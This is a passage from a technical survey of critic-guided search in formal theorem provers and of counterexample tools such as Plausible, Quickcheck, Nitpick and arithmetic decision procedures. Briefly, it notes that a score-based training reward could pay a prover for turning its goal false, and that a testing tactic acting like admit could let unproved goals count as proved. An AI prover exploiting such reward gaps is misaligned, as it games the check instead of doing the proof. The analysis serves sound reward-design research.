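The prover can often get from a sibling back to the successful path. For example, if it unnecessarily rewrites a + b as b + a, it can rewrite it back. But this fails for unsafe tactics. Suppose the successful proof of n + k ≤ m + k starts with induction, and the sibling comes from `clear h₀`, which deletes the hypothesis n ≤ m and leaves a false goal. If some sequence of tactics led from that sibling to the state on the successful path, Lean could combine it with the rest of the successful proof to prove the sibling. Since the sibling is false, no such sequence exists.

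The pair still has the right order, because the false sibling belongs below the state on the path. What the pairs leave open is how far below. Suppose the critic gives these scores:

| State | Score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 0 |
| False sibling | 1 |
| Next state on the proof path | 2 |

These scores satisfy every pair that this part of the tree can produce. The state on the path scores higher than both its parent and the false sibling, and no pair compares the sibling with the parent. So a critic can fit the training data and still score `clear h₀` as progress, though less progress than the correct step.

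This may not matter much for a search, because the critic correctly picks which of the two children to try first. But a training reward based on the change in score would give the prover one point for making its goal false.

Sibling pairs also don't distinguish false siblings from provable ones that the search left unproved. Wu and colleagues disproved some of the theorems in their collection, but neither kind of pair uses a disproved theorem as an example of a bad state.

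The critic still helped the prover search deeper. Proofs from critic-guided search averaged 4.44 steps, against 1.66 for a search that ranked states by the probability of the tactics leading to them. On the 244 competition problems in the test set of the miniF2F benchmark, splitting the attempts between the two searches solved 65.9%, against 59.4% for the second search alone. Wu and colleagues list the lack of a stable way to measure critics as a limitation of their work.

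They also used the critic to choose which unproved theorems to keep searching for proofs of, and kept the half with the highest scores. They spent about 98.5% of their computing time, some 21,000 CPU days, on theorems that they neither proved nor disproved. Nobody knows how many of those were false, but the search would have continued on any false theorem with a high score.

### Distances measured on finished proofs

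Some critics predict how many steps remain in a proof, so a smaller number means a more promising state. *HunyuanProver* (2024) describes a Lean prover that solved 68.4% of miniF2F, and one of its main findings is that an explicitly trained critic is valuable. Liang and colleagues adopted this prediction method from the paper.

A goal's distance to the end of its proof is known only if someone has finished that proof. False goals have no proofs, so they are missing from data labeled with these distances unless the designer adds them and invents a label.

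The clearest example is the prover that Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *REAP*. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model, Reaper-1, both proposes tactics and predicts the remaining cost of a goal. During reinforcement learning, they keep only successful proofs that pass a final check in Lean, calculate the remaining cost at each goal in those proofs, sort the costs into 32 bins and train the model to predict the bin. Every goal in this data is provable. When the search reaches a false goal, the model still returns a prediction over the same bins, based only on the provable goals that the false one resembles.

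Some false goals resemble provable goals that are nearly finished. A goal whose conclusion is False can appear in a finished proof only if its hypotheses contradict each other, and one call to an arithmetic tactic is often enough to close such a goal. A critic trained on finished proofs could reasonably learn to treat `⊢ False` as a sign that the proof is almost done. But `exfalso` produces the same conclusion even when the hypotheses are consistent.

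Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, print a proof that shows how small the visible difference can be. Partway through, a prover has to derive False from these facts about natural numbers:

10 < n, n < 64, x² = n, t³ = n, x < 8 ⊢ False

This goal is provable because a number that is both a square and a cube is a sixth power, and no sixth power lies between 10 and 64. If a prover deletes 10 < n, the goal becomes false, with n = x = t = 1 as a counterexample. The two goals have the same conclusion and share four hypotheses, and the false one is shorter. To tell them apart, a critic has to do some number theory or have learned something equivalent.

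A wrong distance estimate directly affects how Wang and colleagues' search chooses between tactics it has already tried. Each tactic scores γᵈ plus an exploration bonus, where d is the estimated distance after the tactic and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, a false goal with a predicted distance of 1 scores 0.9 before the bonus, while a true goal six steps from the end scores 0.53.

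Splitting a goal makes a false subgoal even harder to detect. When a tactic leaves several independent subgoals, the distance assigned to the whole set is that of its hardest unresolved member. If a true subgoal has a distance of 6 and a false one has a predicted distance of 1, the set has a distance of 6, the same as without the false subgoal. Lample and colleagues' system multiplies scores instead, so a false subgoal with a score of 0.9 lowers the total by 10%.

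A false goal that leads nowhere can look worse as the search continues, because the search averages in the results from below each goal and adds a cost of 1 for every tactic. But Wang and colleagues train only on successful proofs, so the critic never learns from these dead ends. Late in training, they also keep at most two proofs of each theorem, choosing those with the smallest estimated cost, which skews the data further towards goals that are quick to prove.

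Such a critic may still give a false goal a suitably poor score if the goal looks like a long, difficult one. But when it rates a false goal highly, nothing in training corrects the score.

### Rules that prefer short goals

Liang and colleagues combine a distance critic with three hand-written rules because they had seen critics misdirect searches. Besides the oversimplifying tactics mentioned earlier, they describe two other failures. Sometimes the critic keeps favouring similar tactics and the search repeats itself, which they attribute to training data in which a few broadly useful tactics appear very often. At other times, a powerful simplifier runs on a goal it can't simplify and leaves the goal unchanged.

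The paper warns about misapplied proof by contradiction without specifying which Lean command. Its list of tactic scores includes `by_contra` but not `exfalso`.

Their search keeps up to four states in each round. The critic chooses one, and each of the rules chooses one:

- the state that came from the tactic with the highest hand-assigned score
- the state with the fewest separate cases
- the state with the shortest text

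The last two rules can favor false goals. On x > 1 ⊢ x² > 1, `exfalso` leaves a shorter state than `by_contra`, which keeps the negated conclusion as a hypothesis, so the shortest-state rule ranks the unsafe tactic above the safe one. It also favors `clear`, because deleting a hypothesis shortens the state.

Scoring states higher when they have fewer cases left has a similar effect. For n = 0 ∨ n > 0, splitting on n is the right start, but it leaves two cases. `left` scores higher because it leaves only one goal, n = 0, even though that goal is false.

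The hand-assigned scores show the opposite tendency. `by_contra` gets 6, the top score, and `clear` gets 2. `exfalso` and `left` are not listed, so they get the default of 3. But a low score under one rule doesn't remove a state that another rule has chosen, because each rule fills a separate place.

As a way to search, this makes sense. If one of the four places goes to a false goal, the other three may still hold provable states, and the search needs only one of them. Liang and colleagues tested each part by replacing its choice with a random one. These are the numbers of miniF2F problems solved, out of 244:

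| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 177 |
| Random choice instead of the critic | 164 |
| Random choice instead of the tactic scores | 174 |
| Random choice instead of the fewest-cases rule | 173 |
| Random choice instead of the shortest-state rule | 172 |

The critic accounts for 13 solved problems, more than any of the rules. The shortest-state rule appears to be the most useful of the three, although differences of one or two problems mean very little. It looks the most dangerous in theory, but short states are probably a good sign most of the time, since most tactics that simplify a goal make progress.

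Liang and colleagues suggest that removing the rules makes the search more likely to reach unprovable states, but they report only solved problems and don't count the unprovable states in any version. The critic could have chosen false goals quite often and still solved 13 more problems than random choice, so a designer can't work out an error rate for false goals from a table like this one.

Liang and colleagues' setup does exclude one common source of false goals. Their prover can't state a lemma with `have` and prove it later, because Lean raises an error and that branch of the search stops. So a false lemma can't remain in the search as a goal that looks easy. They rightly regard this restriction as a limitation, because difficult proofs need new lemmas.

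### Asking a language model for a score

A language model can serve as a critic without special training. One can describe the task to it and ask for a score, which then depends heavily on the wording of the request.

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, publish their full wording. Their system first plans a proof in English. One model suggests the next step, such as a lemma to prove or a case split, and a critic scores the suggestion from 0 to 100, with up to 25 points for each of four qualities. Another model then tries to write complete Lean proofs that follow the plan.

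Suppose the suggested step for the earlier theorem, x ≤ x² + 1 for real x, is a false one: "Prove that x ≤ x² for every real x, then add 1 to the right-hand side." The first part is the earlier lemma, which fails at x = 1/2.

| Criterion | How the false step does |
|---|---|
| Does it reduce the work left in the main theorem? | Very well, since the theorem follows in one line |
| Does it fit the earlier steps? | Yes, as there are none |
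| Is it specific and ready to use in Lean? | Yes, it is a single `have` |
| Does it avoid repeating earlier steps? | Yes |

The criteria, read literally, allow full marks for a false step because none of them requires the step to be true. The closest is the lowest band, 0 to 20, which covers steps that are "irrelevant, wrong direction, or harmful to the proof". A model that detected the error could use that band, but the instructions don't require it to check for errors.

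The first criterion may even favour false lemmas, because it covers only the main theorem. A stronger lemma leaves less to prove in the main theorem but more in the lemma itself. The strongest possible lemma is a contradiction, which implies every statement, including the main theorem.

Bodla and Yang also limit the critic's answer to three tokens, which is enough for a number but not for testing x = 1/2 first. They average five sampled answers, which reduces random variation but won't help if the model makes the same mistake in all five.

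The total reward for a step is the critic's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus the fraction of complete proofs that compile. That fraction is 0 for every step, true or false, until a proof compiles, and once one compiles the theorem is solved. So while a theorem is unsolved, the difference in reward between a good plan and a false one comes entirely from the critic's score.

With the critic's score as the only reward, the search did slightly worse than sampling complete proofs without a plan. At 32 attempts per problem, it solved 73.7% of miniF2F with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, compared with 75.2% for plain sampling. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, it solved 81.6%, compared with 82.4%, a gap close to the variation between runs. False steps might be part of the reason, but so might the English plans, which can make a good prover follow a poor approach.

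Adding the compiler's reward raised the results to 77.1% and 84.2%. It is hard to see how this helped, since the reward stays at 0 until the theorem has a proof.

The choice of critic model also affected the result. With the same instructions and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B in the other two roles, using DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as the critic raised the result from 84.2% to 86.1%, while using Kimina-Prover-7B lowered it to 82.7%. Some models evidently give more useful scores than others, but we can't tell from these figures whether those models are better at spotting false steps.

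Acharya and colleagues use a language model as the critic and have it estimate something better, the probability that a proof can be completed in a few steps from a given state. A state is the beginning of a proof that Lean has accepted, together with the goal that Lean reports at that point. The correct estimate for a false goal is zero, so the critic has to account for whether the goal is true even though it isn't explicitly asked to. The system also drops states that the critic rates as infeasible.

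But the question put to the critic still doesn't separate false goals from difficult ones. A true goal that needs twenty more steps should also get a low score, and the system may drop it because of that score alone. Conversely, a false goal can look promising because Lean accepted the opening steps, but Lean accepts an opening that ends in `exfalso` even if the remaining goal can't be proved.

### Critic-guided search in late 2026

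Provers have kept improving even though their critics have these weaknesses. The table gives results on the miniF2F test problems. The systems differ greatly in model size and number of attempts, so the table shows the general trend but is not a ranking of the critics.

| System | Year | What the critic estimates | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues | 2022 | Probability of a proof | 41.0% |
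| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | Rank relative to other states | 65.9% |
| *HunyuanProver* | 2024 | Distance to a finished proof | 68.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | 2025 | Distance to a finished proof | 75.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | Remaining cost | 79.9% |
| Acharya and colleagues | 2026 | Chance of finishing in a few steps | 86.9% |
| Bodla and Yang | 2026 | Usefulness of a planned step | 87.1% |

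Much of the progress comes from better models for proposing tactics. Acharya and colleagues used two inexpensive general-purpose models with no extra training. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 71.7% of the problems with five attempts at a complete proof and 86.9% after their search. GPT-6 Luna improved from 61.1% to 82.8%.

They attribute the gain mainly to repeated rounds of search, which added 8 to 13 problems, and to Lean's error messages, which added another 4 or 5. The critic's measured contribution was to cut the cost of the search by 21% to 29%, by selecting which theorems get the full search budget after the first five attempts. Since the benchmark's theorems are meant to be true, that saving is evidence that the critic can judge difficulty, but not that it can recognise a false goal.

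A simpler agent with no critic works one tactic at a time and backtracks when it fails. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it came within three problems of the full system, at about three times the cost. A modern prover can apparently do well with a critic that is often wrong, or with none, if it has enough attempts.

False goals may become more common as provers get better. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led their model to introduce more intermediate claims and make fewer small adjustments. They regard this as a more purposeful way to build a proof, and their results support that view. But each new claim is a goal that might be false, and the critic that scores it was trained only on claims that turned out to be provable.

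## Finding counterexamples by testing and bounded model search

Every false goal has a counterexample, so the simplest way to test whether a goal is false is to try some values. This needs no training data, and a counterexample that Lean has checked refutes the goal whatever score the critic gave it. If none of the values tried is a counterexample, the goal stays unresolved.

### Testing one goal step by step

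In the table of unsafe tactics, `exfalso` turned x > 1 ⊢ x² > 1 into x > 1 ⊢ False. A testing tool would handle the new goal like this:

1. Close the goal over its variables, which gives a single statement: for every x, if x > 1 then False.
2. Generate values for x, for example 0, 1 and 3.
3. Discard 0 and 1, because they violate the hypothesis x > 1.
4. Evaluate the conclusion at x = 3. It is False, so 3 is a counterexample.

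The third step matters because an implication with a false hypothesis is true. If the tool kept 0 and 1, it would count them as passes, and it could report a hundred passes without ever testing the conclusion.

If the goal contains a metavariable, the tool has to wait until a tactic fixes its value.

Any value left after the third step refutes this goal, but other false goals are true for most values one might try. The lemma x ≤ x² fails only between 0 and 1, so a tool that generates only whole numbers will never refute it.

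### How many samples a rare hypothesis needs

Suppose a random sample satisfies all the hypotheses with probability p. The chance that N independent samples include at least one that does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If only one sample in 10,000 satisfies the hypotheses, this gives:

| Samples drawn | Chance of at least one usable sample |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |

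If p is the chance that a sample is usable, it takes about 3/p samples, or 29,956 here, to have a 95% chance of testing the conclusion even once. If the conclusion fails for only a tenth of the usable samples, it takes about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding a counterexample.

Default settings fall well short of this. `slim_check`, the older Lean testing tactic, tries to collect 100 usable samples. According to the Lean community's *Finding counterexamples automatically using slim_check*, samples that violate a hypothesis don't count towards the 100. If one sample in 10,000 satisfies the hypotheses, collecting 100 would take a million draws on average, so in practice a tool stops before then.

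*Counterexample Generation for Higher-Order Logic* (Bulwahn, 2013) describes an Isabelle tool that compiles a goal into an ordinary program and runs millions of tests within seconds. A designer who raises the limit on the number of tests can therefore find counterexamples that turn up only once in 10,000 tests.

Many hypotheses hold much less often. Bulwahn counted how many lists up to a given size are sorted. About one in 250 is sorted at size 10, one in 5,400 at size 12, and one in 174,000 at size 14.

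### Plausible, Quickcheck and QuickChick

Plausible, the current Lean tool for finding counterexamples by testing, began as `slim_check` inside Mathlib. In an online exchange, Hicks and Böving (2024) discussed moving it somewhere smaller, and it is now a separate package.

Plausible needs a decidable proposition, meaning that a program can compute whether it holds at given values. It also needs a way to generate values of every type in the goal, which is automatic for most built-in types. For a new type, the user has to supply code that generates, prints and shrinks values, where shrinking means replacing a counterexample with a simpler one. The *Plausible* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, includes a test of the claim that two arrays of the same length are equal, for which Plausible finds the counterexample [0] and [1].

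*SeQLean* (2026) adapts Plausible to database queries. It generates small databases and looks for one on which two supposedly equivalent queries give different results. According to the paper, Plausible can report a failure only by producing a proof that the property fails. A goal that Plausible reports as false is therefore refuted in the strict sense and needs no further checking.

When `slim_check` finds no counterexample, it behaves like `admit`, a command that closes a goal without proving it. A training pipeline that runs the test as a tactic and then counts the remaining goals would therefore record an unproved goal as proved. The pipeline should instead run the test on a copy of the goal and discard the resulting proof state.

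Isabelle's tool is Quickcheck. Berghofer and Nipkow (2004), in *Random testing in Isabelle/HOL*, introduced it as a random tester, and Bulwahn added three other methods:

- Exhaustive testing tries every combination of values up to a size limit.
- Smart testing uses the definitions of the hypotheses to generate only values that satisfy them.
- Symbolic testing, or narrowing, leaves part of a value open until the evaluation needs it.

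Bulwahn compares random and symbolic testing on a claim about `take n xs`, the first n elements of a list. The claim is that if n ≤ m and m is at most the length of xs, then taking the first m elements of xs and then the first n of those gives the same list as `take n xs`. Only one of the four random samples shown satisfies both hypotheses. Symbolic testing starts with n = 0 and leaves m and xs open, so a single evaluation covers every m and every list for n = 0.

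Quickcheck needs a goal that Isabelle can turn into executable code, and it returns the values of any counterexample it finds. QuickChick, the equivalent for Coq (now called Rocq), needs a checkable property, plus a generator and a printer for each type. It runs the tests as an OCaml program and prints any counterexample. Both tools evaluate the goal outside the proof assistant's kernel, so a designer should substitute the values into the goal and have the kernel confirm that it is false for them before calling the goal refuted.

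### Building values that satisfy the hypotheses

Smart testing helps most when usable values are rare. Bulwahn timed several methods on a claim about sorted lists. Smart testing checked the sorted lists up to size 20 in under a second, while exhaustive testing could not check all lists up to size 15 in an hour.

It also found errors that the simpler methods missed. Bulwahn put typos into the code that deletes an element from a search tree, then tested whether deletion kept the tree balanced and in order. For 2-3 trees, with two minutes per test, these are the numbers of errors found in 20 tests:

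| Method | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Random, 20,000 samples per size | 5 |
| Exhaustive | 7 |
| Smart | 12 |
| Symbolic | 12 |

An hour of exhaustive testing found none of the other five errors. Some of the typos may have been harmless, so there may have been only 12 to find.

Another approach is to choose one variable at a time and work out what follows. Chamarthi and Manolios, in *Automated Specification Analysis Using an Interactive Theorem Prover*, illustrate it with this false claim about integers:

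x = hash(y), y = hash(z), z > 0, w < min(x, y) ⊢ w < z

Random values of x, y and z will almost never satisfy the two equations. But if the tool picks z first, say z = 34, it can calculate y and then x, whereas choosing x first would mean inverting the hash function twice. In this example, x and y are both huge, so w = 42 satisfies the last hypothesis and violates the conclusion.

The implementation refuted four false claims about software designs in 0.49 to 1.38 seconds each. In a few cases random values were not enough, and the types had to be restricted by hand.

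### Nitpick's search for a finite model

In *Nitpick*, Blanchette and Nipkow describe how Isabelle's Nitpick tool turns the search for a counterexample into a large logical formula instead of trying values one by one. A SAT solver then looks for true/false values that satisfy the formula.

Take the false goal that `specialize h 2` produced, f 2 = 0 ⊢ f 3 = 0, where f maps natural numbers to natural numbers. In outline, the translation goes as follows:

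1. Negate the goal. The solver must now find an f with f(2) = 0 and f(3) ≠ 0.
2. Choose a finite size for each type. With size 4, the natural numbers become 0, 1, 2 and 3.
3. Represent f as a table of 16 yes/no entries, one for each question "is f(i) = j?", and require at most one "yes" for each i.
4. Give the table and the negated goal to the solver. A solution might set f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 1, which is a counterexample.
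5. If there is no solution, try other sizes until the time runs out.

Cutting off the natural numbers at 3 could easily produce spurious counterexamples. Nitpick avoids them by treating every larger number as "undefined" and using the truth values true, false and unknown. It reports a counterexample as genuine only if the original goal evaluates to false, as it does here.

Some goals can never be shown definitely false under this scheme. Refuting "some k has property P" requires ruling out every natural number, and a finite table covers only a few of them. Nitpick also can't confirm a hypothesis of the form "for every k", because it can't check the numbers beyond the table. In these cases it switches to a mode that ignores those numbers, and it labels any counterexample it finds "potential".

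Potential counterexamples can be wrong. For every natural number n there is a larger number k, but if a search only covers numbers up to 3, it finds no k for n = 3, so n = 3 looks like a counterexample. A reward designer should treat a goal with only a potential counterexample as unresolved.

Plausible has trouble with "there exists" too. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) extends it to handle the common case where the variable has a bounded range. For example, to test whether some position i < n in an array holds a zero, it is enough to check the positions below n. The extension looks for such bounds in the goal's inequalities and uses Lean tactics to prove that they are valid. Without that proof, the search might stop too early and report a true goal as false.

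### How many false statements these tools catch

Most published success rates come from theorems that researchers altered at random, by replacing constants or swapping arguments. Blanchette and Nipkow tested 200 altered theorems from each of 20 Isabelle theories, with a limit of 10 seconds each. Added together, their results show that Nitpick found genuine counterexamples to 54% of the 4,000 statements. Quickcheck, then a random tester, could execute only 1,127 of the statements. It refuted 59% of those, or 17% of all 4,000.

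Bulwahn's version of Quickcheck could execute far more. These are the totals for 400 altered theorems from each of 13 theories, with a limit of 30 seconds and, where a statement covered all types, a small finite type in their place:

| Method | Refuted, of 5,200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,643 | 51% |
| Exhaustive testing | 2,726 | 52% |
| Symbolic testing | 2,827 | 54% |
| Nitpick | 2,866 | 55% |

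Some altered theorems are still true, so the share of false statements refuted must be somewhat higher than this.

The methods don't all refute the same statements. On a theory about greatest common divisors, symbolic testing refuted 228 statements and Nitpick 216, but together they refuted 239. Bulwahn also gives an example where Quickcheck refuted a faulty claim about integer division instantly, while Nitpick took seven minutes. In another example, about graphs, Nitpick took a few seconds and exhaustive testing about a minute, while random testing failed even with 100,000 samples for each size. The counterexample had only four vertices, but random choices rarely produce the right set of edges.

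Both kinds of tool are fast when they find a counterexample. Random and exhaustive testing found nearly all the counterexamples they would ever find within half a second. Nitpick took about two seconds, including half a second to start up. A short time limit therefore loses few refutations, which helps if a search has thousands of goals to check.

These rates may be too optimistic for false goals that a critic rates as promising. A randomly altered theorem is often false for almost all inputs, while a false lemma from a good prover is more likely to fail only in a corner case, especially if a critic has given it a high score. Bulwahn also warns that some of the altered theorems are odd expressions that no user could type in.

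### Testing subgoals during a proof

Chamarthi, Dillinger and colleagues built a tester into the ACL2 Sedan, a version of ACL2 for teaching and everyday use (*Integrating Testing and Interactive Theorem Proving*, 2011). The tester runs automatically during a proof, but only on subgoals that ACL2 can't simplify any further.

Counterexamples are easier to find if testing waits until the simplifier has run. One example is the false claim that no isosceles triangle has a third side that is longer than 256 and equal to the product of the other two. The tester drew 10,000 random triples, and none satisfied the hypotheses. ACL2's simplifier then reduced one case to a goal with a single variable: if x > 256, then x = 1. Any number above 256 refutes that goal, and the tester converted the counterexample it found back into a triangle with sides 429, 1 and 429.

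Testing has also been used to stop ACL2 from overgeneralising. After each generalisation, the tester searches for a counterexample to the new goal. If it finds one, ACL2 goes back to the old goal and continues without generalising it.

ACL2 had previously needed a hint from the user to switch off generalisation when proving a lemma about matrices. With testing on, it rejected six false generalisations and completed the proof without the hint. This is only one lemma, but it shows how the prover can take an unsafe step, refute the result by testing, and recover. ACL2's current manual page, *Cgen*, mentions many more theorems that ACL2 proves only because testing rejected a bad generalisation, but it gives no count.

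An earlier ACL2 extension by Erickson used a weaker test. It unfolded the recursive functions in a goal to a fixed depth and passed the unfolded goal to the simplifier. If the simplifier couldn't prove the result, the extension treated the generalisation as bad. Chamarthi and colleagues object that the simplifier can also fail on a true goal, so this method may reject a good generalisation.

Random tests may catch a bad generalisation on one run and miss it on the next, so the same proof can succeed and then fail. Chamarthi and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed or testing exhaustively up to a fixed limit. Either would also make a reward repeatable.

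A recent prover, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to steps from a language model. It runs Quickcheck and Nitpick on every new proof state in Isabelle and discards any state with a counterexample. It then ranks only the remaining states, using the probability the model assigned to the steps that led to them.

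In one reported example, a theorem about overflow when a computer adds two signed numbers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to states the search already had, and the tools found counterexamples to 52.3% of the rest, or roughly 2,500 states. The search never continues from a discarded state, so these false states can't all follow from a few early mistakes that the tools had already caught.

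A single theorem picked as an illustration can't establish a general rate, but it suggests that false goals can make up a large part of a search, and that a critic without such a filter would have to recognise thousands of them itself. The full system, which also repairs rejected steps and calls other automatic provers, proved 77.6% of the theorems in a test set from seL4, a verified operating-system kernel.

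### Abstract structures, large numbers and real numbers

Programs are easier to test than much of mathematics because one can run them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Disprove* that the complexity of higher-order logic limits both Nitpick and Plausible, and they train language models to propose counterexamples instead.

Goals about abstract structures are difficult to test because the tool has to generate the structure, such as a type for "let α be any type" or a group for "let G be any group". `slim_check` replaces an arbitrary type with the integers. This is enough to refute the claim that joining two lists in either order gives the same result, but it misses false claims that hold for the integers, such as "every type has at least two elements".

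Nitpick can try small finite types, so it easily refutes claims that fail for one of them. It misses claims that fail only for infinite types. One such claim is that every function from α to α that never repeats an output reaches every element of α. This is true when α is finite but false for the natural numbers, where n ↦ n + 1 never repeats an output and never reaches 0. Nitpick can't find this counterexample by trying finite types because no finite table can represent it.

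A counterexample can also be too large to find by trying values. Consider this goal about natural numbers:

y > 0 ⊢ 61 × y² + 1 ≠ x²

The claim that x² − 61y² = 1 has no solution in positive integers is false, but the smallest counterexample is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The Lean 4 version of *Finding counterexamples automatically using slim_check* gives 100 as the default maximum size for samples. Raising the limit doesn't help much, because a random pair of large numbers will almost never satisfy the equation. Once found, the counterexample is easy to check.

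Real numbers are also hard to test because no algorithm can decide for every pair of them whether one is smaller than the other, so a tool can't just evaluate x ≤ x² at an arbitrary real x. Blanchette and Nipkow saw this effect on a theory about power-series approximations of real functions, where Nitpick found genuine counterexamples to only 26 of 200 altered theorems and Quickcheck could execute only 62 of the 200.

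One workaround is to test fractions, which a computer can compare exactly. Testing x = 1/2 refutes x ≤ x², and the counterexample is valid for the real numbers too. But the false claim that x² ≠ 2 for every real x will pass every such test, because its only counterexamples, √2 and −√2, are not fractions. Refuting it takes a method that solves x² = 2.

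## Deciding goals with arithmetic and algebraic procedures

A solver that works with polynomials can solve x² = 2 and return √2 as a counterexample to the claim that x² ≠ 2 for every real x. Such a solver is a decision procedure, an algorithm that stops with the right answer, true or false, for every goal in some class, called the procedure's fragment.

Unlike testing, a decision procedure can also show that no counterexample exists, so a goal in its fragment stays unresolved only if time or memory runs out.

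To decide a goal, a solver usually takes the hypotheses, adds the negated conclusion and looks for values that satisfy all of them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IneqAgent*, which describes a Lean prover for inequalities, use the solver Z3 this way as a point of comparison. Z3 gives one of three answers:

- `unsat` means that no such values exist, so the goal is true.
- `sat` means that such values exist, so the goal is false.
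- `unknown` settles nothing, and neither does a timeout.

A Lean tactic either proves the goal or fails. It may fail because the goal is false, because the goal lies outside the fragment the tactic handles, or because the tactic isn't a full decision procedure.

| Tool | Fragment | Does failure mean the goal is false? | Counterexample? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grind`, integer solver | Linear integer arithmetic | Yes, if every term is linear and the search finishes | Yes | Exponential at worst |
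| `omega` | Linear integer arithmetic | No | No | Usually low |
| `bv_decide` | Bit-vectors | Yes, if it supports every operation in the goal | Yes | Exponential in the number of bits at worst |
| `linarith` | Linear real arithmetic | Yes, if every term is linear and no hypothesis uses ≠ | No | Usually low |
| `grind`, ordered-field solver | Linear real arithmetic | Only if the printed values check out | Yes | Usually low |
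| `nlinarith` | Some real polynomial goals | No | No | Grows with the number of pairs of hypotheses |
| Z3, cvc5, Maple, Mathematica (outside Lean) | Real polynomial arithmetic | Yes, if the solver reports a solution | Yes | Doubly exponential at worst |

### Integers and bit-vectors

A goal is linear if it only adds variables and multiplies them by constants. One example is 2x + 4y ≠ 5, which holds for all integers x and y because the left side is even. Lean's general-purpose tactic `grind` contains a solver for such goals. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic*, the solver is complete for linear integer arithmetic, and when it fails, it prints values that satisfy the constraints it was working with.

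The linear constraints given to the solver may be weaker than the goal. For example, x * x ≥ 0 is true for every integer, but x * x isn't linear, so the solver treats it as a variable unrelated to x. It then fails and prints x := 0 and x² := −1. Counting this output as a refutation when computing the reward would penalise a true goal. Substituting x = 0 into the original goal gives 0 ≥ 0, which is true, so the output isn't a counterexample.

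The option `qlia` carries a similar risk, because it speeds up the solver by letting it accept fractions as values for integer variables. In an example from the Lean Language Reference, the hypotheses are that 13x + 11y lies between 27 and 30 and that 9x − 7y is at least −10, and the goal is 9x − 7y > 4. The goal follows when x and y are integers, but with the option on, `grind` fails and prints `x := 62/117` and `y := 2`.

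Lean's `omega` implements only part of the algorithm it is named after, so it is not a full decision procedure and can fail on a true linear goal. Rocq's own `omega` has a similar limitation. *Micromega*, by Besson and Makarov, describes Rocq's `lia` as a decision procedure for linear integer arithmetic, and an older edition of the manual, Rocq's *Micromega*, gives a linear goal that `lia` solves and Rocq's `omega` does not.

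Deciding whether a set of linear constraints has an integer solution is NP-complete, and the Lean Language Reference warns that the search can become vast even with very few constraints.

Bit-vectors are numbers with a fixed count of binary digits, as in a computer's registers. An 8-bit number ranges from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 gives 0. So the goal x < x + 1, which is true for natural numbers, is false for 8-bit numbers, with x = 255 as the only counterexample.

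A fixed-width bit-vector goal has finitely many cases, but two 64-bit variables have 2¹²⁸ combinations, too many to check one by one. Lean's `bv_decide` therefore translates the goal into a Boolean formula and gives it to a SAT solver, as Nitpick does with finite models. `bv_decide` returns either a proof that Lean checks or a counterexample. If the goal contains an unsupported operation, the tactic replaces it with an unknown value and warns that the counterexample may be spurious.

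### Linear arithmetic over the real numbers

`linarith`, from Mathlib, proves linear inequalities by adding up multiples of the hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses are 2x < 3y, 2z < 4x and 12y < 4z. Multiplying the first by 4 and the second by 2, then adding all three, gives

8x + 4z + 12y < 12y + 8x + 4z

which simplifies to 0 < 0, so the hypotheses contradict each other. According to Mathlib's documentation, over the rational or real numbers `linarith` succeeds exactly when the inequalities can't all hold.

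This guarantee covers only inequalities and equations. By default, `linarith` ignores hypotheses of the form x ≠ 0, so it fails to prove the true goal x > 0 from x ≥ 0 and x ≠ 0. It also runs on integer goals, but it is incomplete there and can fail on true ones. For instance, it can't rule out 2x = 1 for an integer x, because x = 1/2 satisfies the equation.

`linarith` doesn't return a counterexample either. `grind` has a solver for linear inequalities, which the Lean Language Reference's *Linear Arithmetic Solver* recommends for the real numbers and other types that don't fit into the integers. Lean's developers (2025) extended it to produce counterexamples. In their example, the goal is to derive a contradiction from b ≥ 0, c > b, d > b and b + c < a < b + d. The solver prints a = 7/2, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 3, which satisfy every hypothesis and so show that the goal is false.

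`nlinarith` extends `linarith` to some goals with products. It adds the fact that squares are non-negative, multiplies the hypotheses together in pairs and passes everything to `linarith`. This proves a useful range of inequalities, but failure does not show that an inequality is false, since the proof may need a product that the tactic never tried. Rocq's `psatz` searches more widely and in theory would eventually find any proof, but according to *Micromega* it relies in practice on approximate numerical methods that can miss one.

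### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

There is a complete procedure for real polynomials. The best-known version is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which divides space into finitely many regions, called cells, so that no polynomial in the goal changes sign within a cell. Testing one point in each cell then covers all real values of the variables.

The false lemma x ≤ x² shows how this works with one variable. It is equivalent to x² − x ≥ 0, and x² − x is zero only at 0 and 1. These two points divide the line into five cells:

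| Cell | Sample point | x² − x |
|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | −1 | 2 |
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x > 1 | 2 | 2 |

The third sample is a counterexample. If all five samples had satisfied the inequality, the table would have been a proof.

With two variables, CAD first finds the values of x at which the arrangement of the curves changes. These values split the x-axis into points and intervals, and CAD then divides the vertical line or strip over each one into cells. For the circle x² + y² = 1, the arrangement changes at x = −1 and x = 1. The region to the left of x = −1 is one cell. The line x = −1 has three cells, which are the point on the circle, the part of the line above it and the part below. The strip between −1 and 1 has five, because each vertical line there crosses the circle twice. The right side mirrors the left, so the total is 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 +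 1 = 13 cells.

The worst-case running time of cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) is doubly exponential in the number of variables. If n variables took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, three variables would take 256 steps, four would take 65,536 and five would take more than four billion.

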